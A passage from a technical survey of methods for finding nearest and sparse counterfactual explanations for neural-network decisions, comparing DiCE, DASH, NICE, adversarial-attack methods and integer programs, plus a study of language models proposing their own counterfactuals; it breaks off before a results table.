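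A gradient search that starts at the query can also fail completely. At (−1, −1), both units are off and the gradient of the score is zero, so gradient steps don't move the point.

*GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) adds random noise when its gradient search settles on a poor result, then runs the search again. It adds noise only to features that have already changed, to keep the counterfactual sparse. Its objective also includes a count of changed features, which as written has zero gradient almost everywhere. The count therefore can't guide the gradient steps, but it does affect whether the search restarts.

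### Getting exact zeros

L1 solutions have exact zeros, but ordinary gradient steps rarely produce them. The slope of |δ_j| is 1 or −1 however small δ_j is, so a step of fixed size overshoots zero.

In the linear model with λ = 1, the solution leaves the first feature unchanged and has a remaining gap of 0.125. The penalty pulls the first feature upwards with strength 2 × 0.125 × 3 = 0.75, and the L1 term pulls it towards zero change with strength 1. With a step size of 0.01, a slightly positive change to the feature falls by 0.0025 per step. Once it drops below zero, both pulls point upwards and the next step raises it by 0.0175. The change keeps cycling around zero, so a user would see a tiny adjustment to a feature that should have stayed the same, and with many features there can be hundreds of these adjustments. When Pal and colleagues ran Wachter and colleagues' search under L1 on images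 of handwritten digits, it changed a median of 607 of the 784 pixels, and a median of 274 changes could be undone without losing the desired decision.

Soft-thresholding fixes this by handling the L1 term separately. Each step first follows the gradient of everything else, which gives a provisional change z, and then replaces z with

sign(z) × max(0, |z| − τ),

where τ is the step size times the weight on the L1 term. This formula is the exact minimum of ½(δ − z)² + τ|δ|. In the example, the gradient step moves the first feature from 0 to 0.0075. Since τ is 0.01, thresholding sets it back to exactly 0. The second feature gains 0.01 from the gradient and loses 0.01 to the threshold, so it stays at its solution too.

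### The contrastive explanation method

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) use soft-thresholding in *Explanations based on the Missing* to find "pertinent negatives", features that must be absent for the current classification to hold. For a digit that the network classifies as a 3, the pertinent negative might be a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5.

The objective has four parts:

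- The first is c times the lead of the original class over its strongest rival. Once the rival leads by a chosen margin, increasing its lead further earns nothing.
- The second and third, β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², are the elastic net.
- The last penalises inputs unlike the training data. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress inputs and rebuild them, tends to rebuild unusual inputs badly, so its error serves as the penalty. Dhurandhar and colleagues leave this part out when they have no good autoencoder.

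The search starts with no change. At each step it follows the gradient, applies soft-thresholding, and clips the change so that it only adds to the input. It also extends each step slightly in the direction of the previous one, which speeds up convergence. At the end it returns the change with the smallest elastic-net size among those that switched the class at any step.

Because of the clipping, the method doesn't search for the nearest counterfactual in general. Turning an 8 into a 3, for example, requires erasing ink, which a pertinent negative can't do. The printed algorithm also thresholds by β rather than by β times the step size. With a step size of 0.01, it would minimise an objective whose L1 weight is 100 times the stated one, and its answers would be sparser than those of the stated objective.

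On all three datasets that Dhurandhar and colleagues tested, every pertinent negative changed the network's classification. One dataset contained company invoices that a network with 512 ReLU units had sorted by risk of fraud. Experts reviewed 45 of the explanations and accepted the pertinent negatives in 94.7% of cases. No whole number out of 45 gives that percentage, so it may be an average over several experts.

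### DiCE

DiCE, the method in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, returns several counterfactuals at once, so that a person can choose among them. It starts from k random points and adjusts them together to minimise

average hinge loss + 0.5 × average distance from the query − diversity.

For numeric features, the L1 distance along each feature is divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), and the results are averaged. Each categorical feature counts as 1 if it changes and 0 otherwise.

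The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − score), where the score is positive when the decision is yes. The slope of this loss is constant until the loss reaches zero, so a fixed weight can be enough to reach the target, whereas the squared penalty needs an ever larger λ. But the hinge loss reaches zero only at a score of 1, which is a probability of 73% after a sigmoid. In the linear example with plain L1 distance, the change would therefore be 11/4 = 2.75 instead of 2.5, which is 10% too large.

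Diversity moves the answers further still. It is the determinant of a matrix with entries 1/(1 + distance between counterfactuals i and j). For two counterfactuals at distance D from each other, this is

1 − 1/(1 + D)²,

which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if D = 1. Suppose one stays at the nearest point while the other moves directly away from the query. Each unit of movement adds 0.25 to the distance part of the objective. The gain in diversity is larger than that until the two are exactly 1 apart, so the minimum is not two copies of the nearest counterfactual.

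Afterwards, DiCE takes the numeric features with small changes and restores their original values one at a time for as long as the decision stays the same. A change is small if it is below the smaller of the MAD and a low percentile of the feature's typical deviations. This step is necessary because the gradient steps don't produce changes of exactly zero.

In tests on 500 people from each of four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when it returned ten for each person. Searching from several random starts without the diversity term produced more duplicates as the number of counterfactuals requested increased.

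### Stepping to a local linear boundary

Research on adversarial perturbations offers a more direct approach. Let Δ be the amount by which the score at the current point falls short of the decision threshold, and let g be the gradient of the score there. Substituting g for w and Δ for r in the closed form for linear models gives the shortest step to the boundary of the local linear approximation. DeepFool, a 2016 attack, takes this step, recalculates Δ and g at the new point, and repeats until the decision changes.

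Pal and colleagues prove that the step lands exactly on the boundary if it stays within one linear region. Over several steps, however, the total change can be longer than necessary, because each step is the shortest from its own starting point, which after the first step is no longer the query. Suppose the score is the smaller of x₁ − 1 and (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 0.75, which a ReLU network can compute. From (0, 0), the first L2 step goes to (1, 0), where the second formula is smaller and gives a score of −0.25. The next step ends on the boundary at (1.25, 0.25), at distance 1.27 from the query. The nearest counterfactual is (1, 0.5), at distance 1.12.

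The FAB attack reduces this drift by projecting both the current point and the query onto the local boundary and combining the two results. It then moves back towards the query as far as it can without losing the changed classification.

Another approach fixes a maximum distance ε from the query and uses projected gradient descent to raise the score, returning the candidate to the ball of radius ε after each step. Pal and colleagues run this inside a binary search over ε. MACE and MIP-EXP also use binary search, but their exact solvers can prove that no counterfactual exists within ε, which a failed gradient search cannot do.

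### Methods that need no gradients

Growing Spheres, a 2018 method by Laugel and colleagues, needs only the model's decisions. It samples random points in shells of increasing radius around the query until one gets the desired decision, then restores each feature's original value where it can.

Random sampling gets much harder as the number of features grows. Suppose the boundary is flat and 1 unit from the query under L2. With 20 features, the sampling radius has to reach about 1.6 before one random point in 1,000 crosses the boundary, and with 100 features it has to reach about 3.3. Restoring features to their original values afterwards shortens the change, but the search may have started from a poor point.

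Brughmans and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, start from real data instead:

1. Find the nearest past case that has the desired decision and that the model classified correctly.
2. For each feature in which the query differs from that case, try copying the case's value into the query.
3. Keep the copy with the highest reward. If the decision hasn't changed, repeat with the remaining features.

The reward can be the gain in score per feature, the gain per unit of distance, or a version that favours plausible inputs. The search always ends with a valid answer, because copying every feature from the past case reproduces that case. The answer is never further from the original input than the past case is, because the distance is a sum of separate contributions from each feature.

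The refused applicant in the earlier example has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. Suppose the nearest approved customer has a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $31,000. Copying only the salary leaves the score at −$15,000, but copying only the balance raises it to $5,000, so NICE returns a balance of $31,000. The nearest L1 counterfactual is a balance of $30,000, but NICE can't find it because it only copies values from the approved customer.

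### DASH

DASH, which Pal and colleagues published in October 2026, combines several of these ideas for ReLU networks. It keeps up to 16 promising points that don't yet have the desired decision, starting with the query alone, and runs for at most ten rounds:

1. It changes one feature at a time. Multiplying the absolute weights of successive layers gives a number L_j, the most that the score can change per unit of feature j. No change to feature j alone can succeed if it is smaller than Δ/L_j, so DASH tries 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times that amount in both directions. It also tries both ends of the feature's allowed range and every allowed category.
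2. It ranks the unsuccessful points by their distance from the query plus an estimate of the distance still to go. The estimate assumes that the score will keep rising at the average rate so far. DASH keeps the best 16 and avoids near-duplicates.
3. From each of these, it steps towards the local linear boundary, trying lengths from an eighth of the estimate to 32 times it. It also tries versions that change only the 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 features with the largest gradients.
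4. It takes steps in the same directions from the original query, which reduces the drift seen with DeepFool.
5. It keeps the closest valid point so far and carries the best unsuccessful ones into the next round.

A final binary search moves the numeric features back towards the query as far as possible without reverting the network's decision. The program runs the network on many candidates at once to save time.

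On the two-unit network, L₁ and L₂ are both 2. The query (0, 0) is 2 short of the threshold, so the first one-feature move goes to (1, 0), which is 1 short. In the next round, the smallest move is 0.5, which reaches (1.5, 0), the L1-nearest counterfactual.

DASH keeps every candidate within the limits on each feature and checks the decision before returning an answer, so any answer it returns is valid. It doesn't guarantee anything about the distance, and if it returns nothing, a counterfactual may still exist.

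Pal and colleagues compared DASH with exact solvers on networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers. With 60 seconds per query, the solvers proved the minimum distance in 3,448 of 5,400 cases (64%). These are the proofs mentioned earlier. DASH returned a valid answer in every proven case. Its distance was within 5% of the minimum in 99.0% of the proven cases under L1, 95.9% under L2 and 92.3% under L-infinity.

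These are the results for the 1,071 proven L1 cases. The last two columns divide each valid answer's distance by the true minimum.

| Method | Valid | Valid and within 5% of the minimum | Median ratio | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 100% | 99.0% | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 98.5% | 76.8% | 1.00 | 87 |
| FAB | 39.8% | 39.6% | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Projected gradients with binary search | 98.9% | 30.7% | 1.51 | 2,001 |
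| DeepFool | 31.2% | 21.8% | 1.02 | 2.28 |
| NICE | 99.2% | 21.3% | 1.25 | 548 |
| Growing Spheres | 88.6% | 18.6% | 1.18 | 28 |
| DiCE | 99.2% | 5.7% | 1.70 | 521 |

Wachter and colleagues' search came within 0.001 of the true minimum in 97.6% of cases on loan data with ten numeric features, but in 41.7% on the Adult data, where most inputs encode categories. Gradient steps can't move directly from one category to another, while DASH tries each category.

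FAB and DeepFool have low validity partly because they ran without the limits on what may change. FAB usually reached the desired decision, but often by changing something fixed, such as a person's age. Across all L1 cases where both FAB and DASH gave valid answers, FAB's was closer 315 times and DASH's 149 times, with the rest tied. A version of FAB that respected these limits might therefore compete well with DASH.

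The proven cases are also skewed towards small networks and nearby boundaries, because those are the ones exact solvers finish. Across all 9,000 cases, Pal and colleagues could compare each method only with the best distance found by any of the heuristics. DASH came within 5% of that distance in 94.6% of cases, while the next best method did so in 41.1%. DASH's median time was 0.061 seconds. But the best distance includes DASH's own results, so this comparison can't detect a closer counterfactual that every method missed.

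DASH is weaker on images. With 784 pixels and no limits beyond the brightness range, it came within 5% of the best known L1 distance for 45.3% of digits, compared with 98.7% for FAB. It took about 62 seconds per image, while FAB took 0.17. DASH looks like the best of these methods for a lender with mixed data and a few dozen features, but an adversarial attack is the better choice for images.

### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

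A language model can also make decisions about people, and a user may ask it what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, from September 2025, tested whether the replies are valid counterfactuals and close to the original input. The researchers built three small datasets containing every possible combination of two to four features, such as 1,600 combinations of a house's area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They asked seven models to classify every combination, for example as a house worth more or less than $1.5 million. The answers gave each model's complete decision boundary, so the researchers could look up the true nearest counterfactual for any input.

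They then asked the model to revise each input so that its answer would change. One version of the request set no further condition, and the other asked for the smallest change and defined the distance. Their main distance was the average change across features, each divided by its range, which is a scaled form of L1. Excess distance is the distance of the model's counterfactual minus the smallest possible distance, averaged over valid answers only. A value of 1 would span the whole dataset. OpenAI's o3 gave these results:

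| Dataset | Validity, any change | Excess distance | Validity, smallest change | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.163 | 49.6% | 0.018 |
| House prices | 100% | 0.419 | 40.3% | 0.015 |
| Heart disease | 100% | 0.499 | 31.8% | 0.021 |

When the prompt didn't request a small change, o3 often proposed an extreme one. For a house worth over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Requesting a small change made most of its changes too small to alter its decision. The low excess distances in the last column are partly a selection effect, because a very small change only succeeds when the input is already close to the decision boundary. Across all models and datasets, only 14.9% of answers to prompts that requested a small change were nearest counterfactuals.

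The result doesn't depend on the choice of distance. With L1 divided by the MAD, the request lowered Llama 3.3 70B's validity from 100% to 12.7% and its excess distance from 0.140 to 0.017. With scaled L2, validity fell from 100% to 11.9%. The researchers label this test as using house prices, but its figures for the main distance match Llama's income results exactly, so it probably used the income data. The printed MAD formula lacks the absolute value, presumably by mistake, since every MAD would then be zero.

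Bad arithmetic doesn't explain the failures, because o3 always identified the closest of four candidates and the two DeepSeek reasoning models did so at least 98% of the time. Inconsistent decisions don't explain them either, since 91.4% of Llama's invalid counterfactuals failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. In 30 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found no attempt by the model to predict its own decision on the revised input. Telling the model to make such predictions raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

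These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. A program can also avoid self-prediction by submitting each candidate to the model in a fresh conversation and keeping the nearest one that changes the decision. For the house-price data, checking every candidate takes only 1,600 questions.

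## How much distance sparsity costs

Limiting how many features can change never brings the nearest counterfactual closer, because it only removes candidates. How much further away it moves depends on the model and the distance measure. In a linear model with unbounded features, the limit doesn't increase the L1 distance, because changing a single feature already gives a nearest counterfactual, but it usually increases the L2 distance.

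### The price in a linear model

If only k features may change, the best choice under L2 is the k features with the largest weights. The distance is then the shortfall r divided by the L2 size of those weights. These are the results for weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a shortfall of 10:

| Features allowed to change | L2 distance | L1 distance of the same change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
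| 3 | 1.86 | 3.10 |
| 4 | 1.83 | 3.33 |

When a few features dominate the score, changing only two can be enough to get within 10% of the smallest L2 distance. Sparsity adds much more distance when many features contribute equally. With 100 equal weights, for example, changing all 100 features takes an L2 distance of 1, changing ten takes 3.16, and changing one takes 10.

### Sixty-four changes or three

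Villani and colleagues compared sparse and L2-nearest counterfactuals on the Lending Club loans, using the small networks described earlier. The table gives averages over valid answers. The FACE method returns real cases from the dataset.

| Method | L2 distance | Inputs changed | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICE | 0.0145 | 64.04 | 100% |
| PICE (Sparse) | 2.13 | 3.03 | 86.8% |
| COGS | 0.386 | 3.39 | 100% |
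| NICE | 3.09 | 7.79 | 100% |
| FACE | 8.24 | 11.66 | 100% |

The sparse variant's counterfactuals are 147 times as far away as PICE's. Sparsity can't explain all of that, because COGS changes almost as few inputs and its counterfactuals are only 27 times as far away as PICE's.

The difference seems to come mostly from which features each method changes. The sparse variant changes only features chosen by the modeller or with a measure of feature importance. It freezes the others, so their contributions to the first layer become constants, and runs PICE on the smaller network. This gives the exact L2-nearest counterfactual for the chosen features, so a poor search can't be why it is further from the query than COGS's. The choice of features also explains the lower validity, because for 13.2% of queries no change to the chosen features alters the decision.

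COGS chooses features separately for each query. It comes from Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, and minimises

‖δ‖₁ + λ × (number of features changed).

Virgolin and Fracaros use L1 because they think it reasonable that a person's total effort is the sum of the efforts for each feature, and that each effort grows in proportion to the change. They add a count of the changed features because people can work on only a few at a time, even if changing more would take less total effort. They search with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates so far. It doesn't guarantee the best answer or minimise L2, so counterfactuals with three or four changes may exist at an average distance below 0.386.

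In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, the extra distance needed to change only one feature can depend heavily on which feature it is. From the query (0, 0), the L2-nearest counterfactual is (1, 1), at distance 1.414. Changing only x₁ requires a distance of 1.5, or 6% more. Changing only x₂ requires 2, or 41% more, and if x₂ could not exceed 1.8, no counterfactual would exist that changes only x₂. Both features have the same weight at the query, so ranking them by those weights would not show that x₁ is the better choice.

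### What counts as one change

PICE's count of 64 is also misleading because it includes every input used to encode a category. Marital status, for example, has seven options, each with its own input. An L2 counterfactual can change all seven inputs slightly, which counts as seven changes. Switching from single to married changes two inputs, but the applicant would call it one change.

Most of the 64 changes are probably of this kind. FACE returns real borrowers, who presumably differ from the query in most respects, yet they differ in only 11.66 inputs on average. PICE's changes are also tiny, about 0.002 each if all 64 were the same size.

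Rounding PICE's answers to real categories shows more clearly what changes they would require. If each changed category counts as 1, the rounded answers have an average distance of 4.48. Numeric features contribute at most about 0.015 of this, so the rounded answers switch between four and five categories on average. At most 27% of COGS's answers can include a full category switch, because a switch makes the L2 distance at least √2 (about 1.41) and COGS's average distance is 0.386.

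Even the factor of 27 therefore overstates the price of sparsity, because PICE's 0.0145 relies on fractions of categories that no applicant can have.

### Smallest sets and minimal sets

A set of features is smallest-count if changing them can alter the decision and no set with fewer features can do so. It is subset-minimal if changing them can alter the decision but changing only some of them can't. Every smallest-count set is subset-minimal, but not the reverse. For example, the earlier classifier outputs yes if the third feature is on, or if the first and second are both on. For a query with all three off, the smallest-count set contains only the third feature. The set of the first and second features is also subset-minimal, because changing either one alone doesn't alter the decision.

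Ignatiev and colleagues compute subset-minimal sets. They start with every feature free to change and test the features one at a time. If a solver finds that the decision can still change with a feature held at its original value, that feature stays fixed from then on. The result depends on the order of testing. In the example, testing the third feature first leaves the first two free to change, while testing it last leaves only the third free.

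Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that, for models written as Boolean formulas, finding a subset-minimal explanation is NP-hard but takes at most n calls to a satisfiability solver, where n is the number of features. They give no such bound for finding the explanation with the fewest features or the nearest one.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested their method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. Their ReLU networks had hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. The last column shows how often the subset-minimal set of changes was no larger than the other method's.

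| Method | Valid answers | Mean features changed | Median | Subset-minimal set no larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset-minimal set | 100% | 2.06 | 1 | – |
| DiCE | 100% | 2.08 | 2 | 79.9% |
| Growing Spheres | 98.3% | 9.84 | 9 | 97.2% |
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 89.4% | 20.12 | 15 | 99.7% |

DiCE found a smaller set in about 20% of cases, so the subset-minimal sets in those cases were not the smallest. On "promoters", a dataset with 58 features, DiCE changed 4.20 features on average, while the subset-minimal sets contained 6.12. The average smallest-count set must therefore have fewer than 2.06 features.

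Ignatiev and colleagues ran DiCE with a method that samples points near the query and needs no gradients, unlike the search described in the previous section. They used 1,000 samples and a step afterwards that undoes unnecessary changes. InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE* lists methods of both kinds.

The figure of 20.12 features for Wachter and colleagues' search reflects the software used, a Python library called mlxtend, and an exact L1 solver could give far sparser answers. The software minimised L1 distance on features scaled to run from 0 to 1, but it starts from a random row that the model already assigns to the desired class, and such a row usually differs from the query in most features. Numerical searches also rarely return a feature to exactly its original value. In addition, the software aims for a probability of 1, which pushes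 the answer well past the boundary.

Growing Spheres changed only 3.51 features on average when Ignatiev and colleagues applied it to models built from decision trees. A tree's output can change only when a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds, which probably makes it easier to restore features to their original values.

The experimental results don't include distances. A subset-minimal explanation can use any value within a feature's range, so an explanation that changes a single feature may move it from one end of its range to the other. Ignatiev and colleagues note that another integer program can minimise the size of the change once the features are chosen.

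### The features that have to stay fixed

A short list of changes usually depends on other features staying the same. Ignatiev and colleagues guarantee the new decision by also listing features to keep, which they call the "support".

For the ReLU networks, the support contained 20.58 features on average, so a complete explanation would be something like "change these two features and keep these 21 as they are". On average, 17.4% of features were free to vary, and in 21.8% of cases none were. Choosing new values that give the desired class a larger lead raised the share of free features to 22.2%, though this probably makes the change to the input larger. For the tree models, the support contained 8.24 features on average.

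Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always provide an explanation that mentions only changed features and guarantees a different decision whatever the other features are. Suppose a model outputs yes when exactly one of two features is on, and the query has both off. Turning on one feature changes the decision only if the other stays off, and turning on both gives a no again, so any explanation that guarantees a yes has to mention the unchanged feature.

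Sparsity and closeness do not always conflict. In a linear model with no limits on feature values, requiring sparsity does not increase the L1 distance. Amgoud and Cooper's impossibility theorems do not establish a conflict, since none of their nine axioms involves distance or the number of features. Amgoud and Cooper place subset-minimal, smallest-count and distance-based methods in one family, whose members differ only in how they rank valid answers.

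### L1 as a substitute for the L0 count

The L0 count is hard to minimise because each feature's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the feature moves. The integer program described earlier lets a feature change by at most M × v, where M is the largest permitted change and v is 0 or 1. If v can be a fraction, the solver sets it to |δ|/M, where δ is the feature's change, and the sum of the v values becomes the L1 distance with each feature's change divided by its M. The minimum of this scaled L1 distance, rounded up, is a lower bound on how many features have to change.

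For a linear model, minimising this scaled distance changes the fewest features needed to raise the score by r, apart from ties. It starts with the feature that can add most to the score over its allowed range, and uses up that range before moving to the next feature, until the total increase reaches r.

How L1 is scaled can affect how many features change. Suppose two features have weights of 5 and 4, can change by at most 1 and 3, and must together raise the score by 10. Minimizing plain L1 raises the first feature to its limit and the second by 1.25, for a total distance of 2.25. Minimizing L1 scaled by each feature's range changes only the second, by 2.5, because over their full ranges the first can add 5 to the score and the second 12. Dividing by the MAD doesn't guarantee the fewest changes, because the MAD doesn't reflect how far a feature can move.

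In a ReLU network, even the scaled version can fail when features reinforce each other. Consider

score = 3x₁ − 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 3,

with both features between 0 and 4 and the query at (0, 0). Raising x₁ alone adds 1 to the score per unit, so it has to reach 3. Raising both together adds 3 per unit, so (1, 1) is enough. L1 and L2 both choose (1, 1), while the smallest count gives x₁ = 3, which is 50% further under L1 and more than twice as far under L2. With its extra charge of λ per feature, the COGS objective is 2 + 2λ for the first answer and 3 + λ for the second, so it prefers the single change when λ is above 1.

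L1 distance is a good substitute for counting changed features when features contribute separately, their scales reflect how far they can move, and the solver returns exact zeros. Otherwise, counting the changed features directly is safer.

### Practical compromises

One option is to use L1 only to choose which features to change. The program finds the L1-nearest counterfactual, fixes the features that counterfactual leaves unchanged, and minimises L2 over the rest. The second step always has a valid answer because the L1 counterfactual is one of its candidates. PICE's sparse variant could choose features for each applicant this way, which would give answers to the 13.2% of queries that now have none. In the two-unit network, the L1 step chooses x₁ and the second step returns (1.5, 0), which is 6% further away than the L2 minimum.

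A stricter option is to minimise L2 distance while changing at most k features. An integer program can enforce this limit by requiring the 0/1 variables described above to sum to at most k. The solver then chooses the features and their new values together, so it can't pick a poor set as the two-step method might. However, this is a mixed-integer quadratic program, and the solver may not finish on a large network.

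A third option is to charge for both distance and the number of changes, as COGS does. Furman, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlowNet*, train a separate network to propose counterfactuals one feature at a time, with more desirable ones appearing more often. If two valid answers are equally plausible, it favours the one with the smaller value of

λ_d × distance + λ_s × (features changed − 1).

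Some tests gave distance a weight of 1 and each changed feature a weight of 0.4, so changing an extra feature was worthwhile if it shortened the distance by more than 0.4. Users can also limit the number of changed features.

On Lending Club data, this method changed fewer numeric features than DiCE and changed them less, with an average numeric distance of 0.56 against 0.82. But it changed 41% of the categorical features, compared with 19% for DiCE, and only 94% of its answers were valid, compared with 100% for DiCE. Some of the improvement in the numeric features may therefore have come from changing more categorical features instead.

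A lender can also let applicants choose among the nearest counterfactual that changes one feature, the nearest that changes two, and so on. In the table for the linear model above, changing a second feature shortens the L2 distance by 20%, a third by another 7% and a fourth by less than 2%, so few applicants would have reason to consider changing more than two.

To measure how much distance sparsity adds, it is better to limit the number of changed features than to penalize each change, because a penalty can miss useful counterfactuals. Suppose the smallest distances with one, two and three changes are 5, 4.5 and 2. Two changes beat one only if the penalty per change is below 0.5, and beat three only if it is above 2.5, so no penalty selects two changes.

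The nearest counterfactual that changes only one feature is often easy to compute exactly. When only one feature can change, the network's score is a piecewise-linear function of that feature's value. For a network with one hidden layer of n units, this function has at most n + 1 pieces, so a program can check each feature in turn even when a full search is impractical. The median subset-minimal set in Ignatiev and colleagues' experiments contained one feature, so at least half of those predictions had a one-feature counterfactual. If two features can change, a model with 20 features has 190 pairs to check.

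Existing software may not directly produce a set of counterfactuals that each change a different number of features. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) found that most Python libraries focused on methods that return a single counterfactual, so a lender might have to run a separate search for each number.

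## When the nearest counterfactual is unrealistic or stops working

The nearest valid counterfactual can still be of little use. It may describe an input unlike any real one, or stop working as soon as the lender retrains its model.

### The same problem as an adversarial attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) points out that the penalised objective described earlier can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactuals. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent. It also proves upper bounds on the distance between the counterfactuals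 and adversarial examples these methods produce, and checks the bounds on real data.

Wachter and colleagues object that such attacks aren't sparse and that the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images". A sparse distance addresses only the first objection. An L1 attack on a handwritten digit may change just a few pixels but still leave isolated specks that no pen would make. Wachter and colleagues wanted more research on what real images have in common before anyone relied on counterfactuals to explain image classifiers.

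Freiesleben argues that adversarial examples differ from counterfactuals in two ways. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual only needs a different output from the query's, which may be correct. A counterfactual should also be as close to the query as possible, whereas an adversarial example can be further away if the model still misclassifies it. For example, one well-known attack uses a visible sticker to make an image classifier output "toaster".

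In Freiesleben's loan example, an applicant could get the loan if her salary were €5,000 higher and she had one fewer outstanding loan. She could also get it by listing two more pets than she owns. Freiesleben counts the false listing as an attack because nothing about her has changed.

His first criterion works well for digits, since anyone can see which digit an image shows. It is harder to apply to credit, because nobody knows whether a hypothetical applicant with $5,000 more in the bank would repay. A bank therefore often can't tell whether its nearest counterfactual is a misclassified input.

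Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, ask why counterfactuals seem to explain decisions and adversarial examples don't, if the two are formally equivalent. They attribute the difference to whether the changed quantities mean something to people, as a higher salary does to an applicant and a slightly brighter pixel does not. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret the hidden layers.

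An unrealistic counterfactual can still reveal something about the model. Freiesleben describes a long disagreement about why adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues thought they lie in improbable regions missing from the training and test data. Ilyas and colleagues later showed that they arise from patterns in the training data that predict the class well but people don't use. If that is right, a nearly invisible change that alters the decision shows what the network relies on. This could help a developer, even though the change is useless as advice.

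### Which distance strays further from real data

Researchers often measure realism with the local outlier factor, or LOF. It compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around the point's neighbours. For a point x and a chosen number of neighbours k, the calculation is:

1. Find the k nearest neighbours of x in the data, and the distance from each of them to its own kth nearest neighbour.
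2. For each neighbour, take that distance or the neighbour's distance from x, whichever is larger. This is the reachability distance.
3. Divide 1 by the average reachability distance to get the density at x.
4. Divide the average density at the neighbours by the density at x.

An LOF near 1 means x is typical, and a much larger one means it is an outlier. Suppose four customers have balances of $30,000, $31,000, $32,000 and $33,000, and k = 1. A counterfactual balance of $36,000 is $3,000 from the nearest customer, who is $1,000 from the next one, so the counterfactual's LOF is 3. If the customers' balances were $3,000 apart, the same gap would give an LOF of 1.

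Neither L1 nor L2 distance accounts for correlations between features. Suppose income and savings, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.45. With a weight of 3 on income, a weight of 4 on savings and a shortfall of r = 10, the L1 answer raises savings alone by 2.5, which shifts the difference by 5.6 of its standard deviations. The L2 answer, (1.2, 1.6), shifts it by only 0.9, so it describes a much more typical person. But if the weight on income is −3, the L2 answer lowers income and raises savings, which shifts the difference by 6.3 standard deviations and makes the L1 answer slightly more realistic.

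Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, allow a direct comparison. They searched for L1- and L2-nearest counterfactuals on five datasets, using ReLU networks with two layers of 128 units. HELOC contains applications for home equity credit, and CTG contains recordings of fetal heart rate. Each answer scored +1 if LOF classed it as typical and −1 if it was an outlier. The average scores imply these shares of outliers:

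| Dataset | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 25.5% | 12.5% |
| German Credit | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| CTG | 3.0% | 0% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| Adult | 45.5% | 45.5% |

L2 gave fewer outliers on the first three datasets. The comparisons on the other two are unreliable because the L2 search must have missed the nearest points. On the Taiwanese data, the L2 counterfactuals were 2.84 away on average, but the nearest real cases with the desired decision were only 2.18 away. On Adult, the L2 counterfactuals were 0.18 away. The L1 counterfactuals were 0.12 away under L1, so they were at most 0.12 away under L2, because L2 distance never exceeds L1 distance.

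The evidence therefore suggests that L2 has a modest advantage on tables of numbers. Part of this advantage may come from how realism was measured, since the LOF software uses L2 distance by default. L2 is at a disadvantage with categories because it proposes fractions of a category, as described earlier. Neither distance keeps counterfactual images realistic, because L2 tends to add faint noise everywhere and L1 tends to add specks.

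### Searching only regions with real cases

*Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2024) adds a realism constraint to the integer program for the nearest counterfactual. The counterfactual's local outlier factor (LOF) must be at most a threshold t.

With k = 1, the density at a data point is 1 divided by the distance to its nearest neighbour. LOF is then the ratio of two distances, as in the bank balance example, or 1 if that ratio is below 1. For t = 1, the counterfactual must be no further from its nearest data point than that data point is from its own nearest neighbour.

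To write this as constraints, let q_i be 1 if data point x_i is the nearest to the counterfactual x′ and 0 otherwise. Let s_i be the distance from x_i to its own nearest neighbour, which the program can calculate in advance, and let M be a very large number. The constraints are then

- q₁ + … + q_n = 1
- d(x′, x_j) ≥ d(x′, x_i) − M(1 − q_i) for every i and j
- d(x′, x_i) ≤ t·s_i + M(1 − q_i) for every i.

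When q_i is 0, the large M switches off the conditions for x_i. Under L1, each distance is a sum of absolute values, which a program can express with linear constraints and some extra 0/1 variables. Under L2, the constraints are quadratic. Tsiourvas and colleagues prove the same for any fixed k.

These constraints add at least one 0/1 variable per data point, or more than 32,000 for the Adult training data. Tsiourvas and colleagues therefore avoid searching the whole network at once. They search only "live" regions, meaning linear regions that contain at least one real case with the desired decision:

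1. Sort the real cases with the desired decision by distance from the query.
2. Run the network on them to find their activation patterns, and keep the m nearest distinct regions.
3. Solve one small program in each region, with or without the LOF limit.
4. Return the closest answer.

Fixing the activation pattern removes all the 0/1 variables for the network's units. In the tests of PICE described earlier, Villani and colleagues also found that searching only regions that contain data barely increased the distance to the counterfactual on two datasets.

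Tsiourvas and colleagues tested the method with L2 distance, m = 5 and networks of six layers. These are the results for 20 people in the Adult data, with 200 units per layer:

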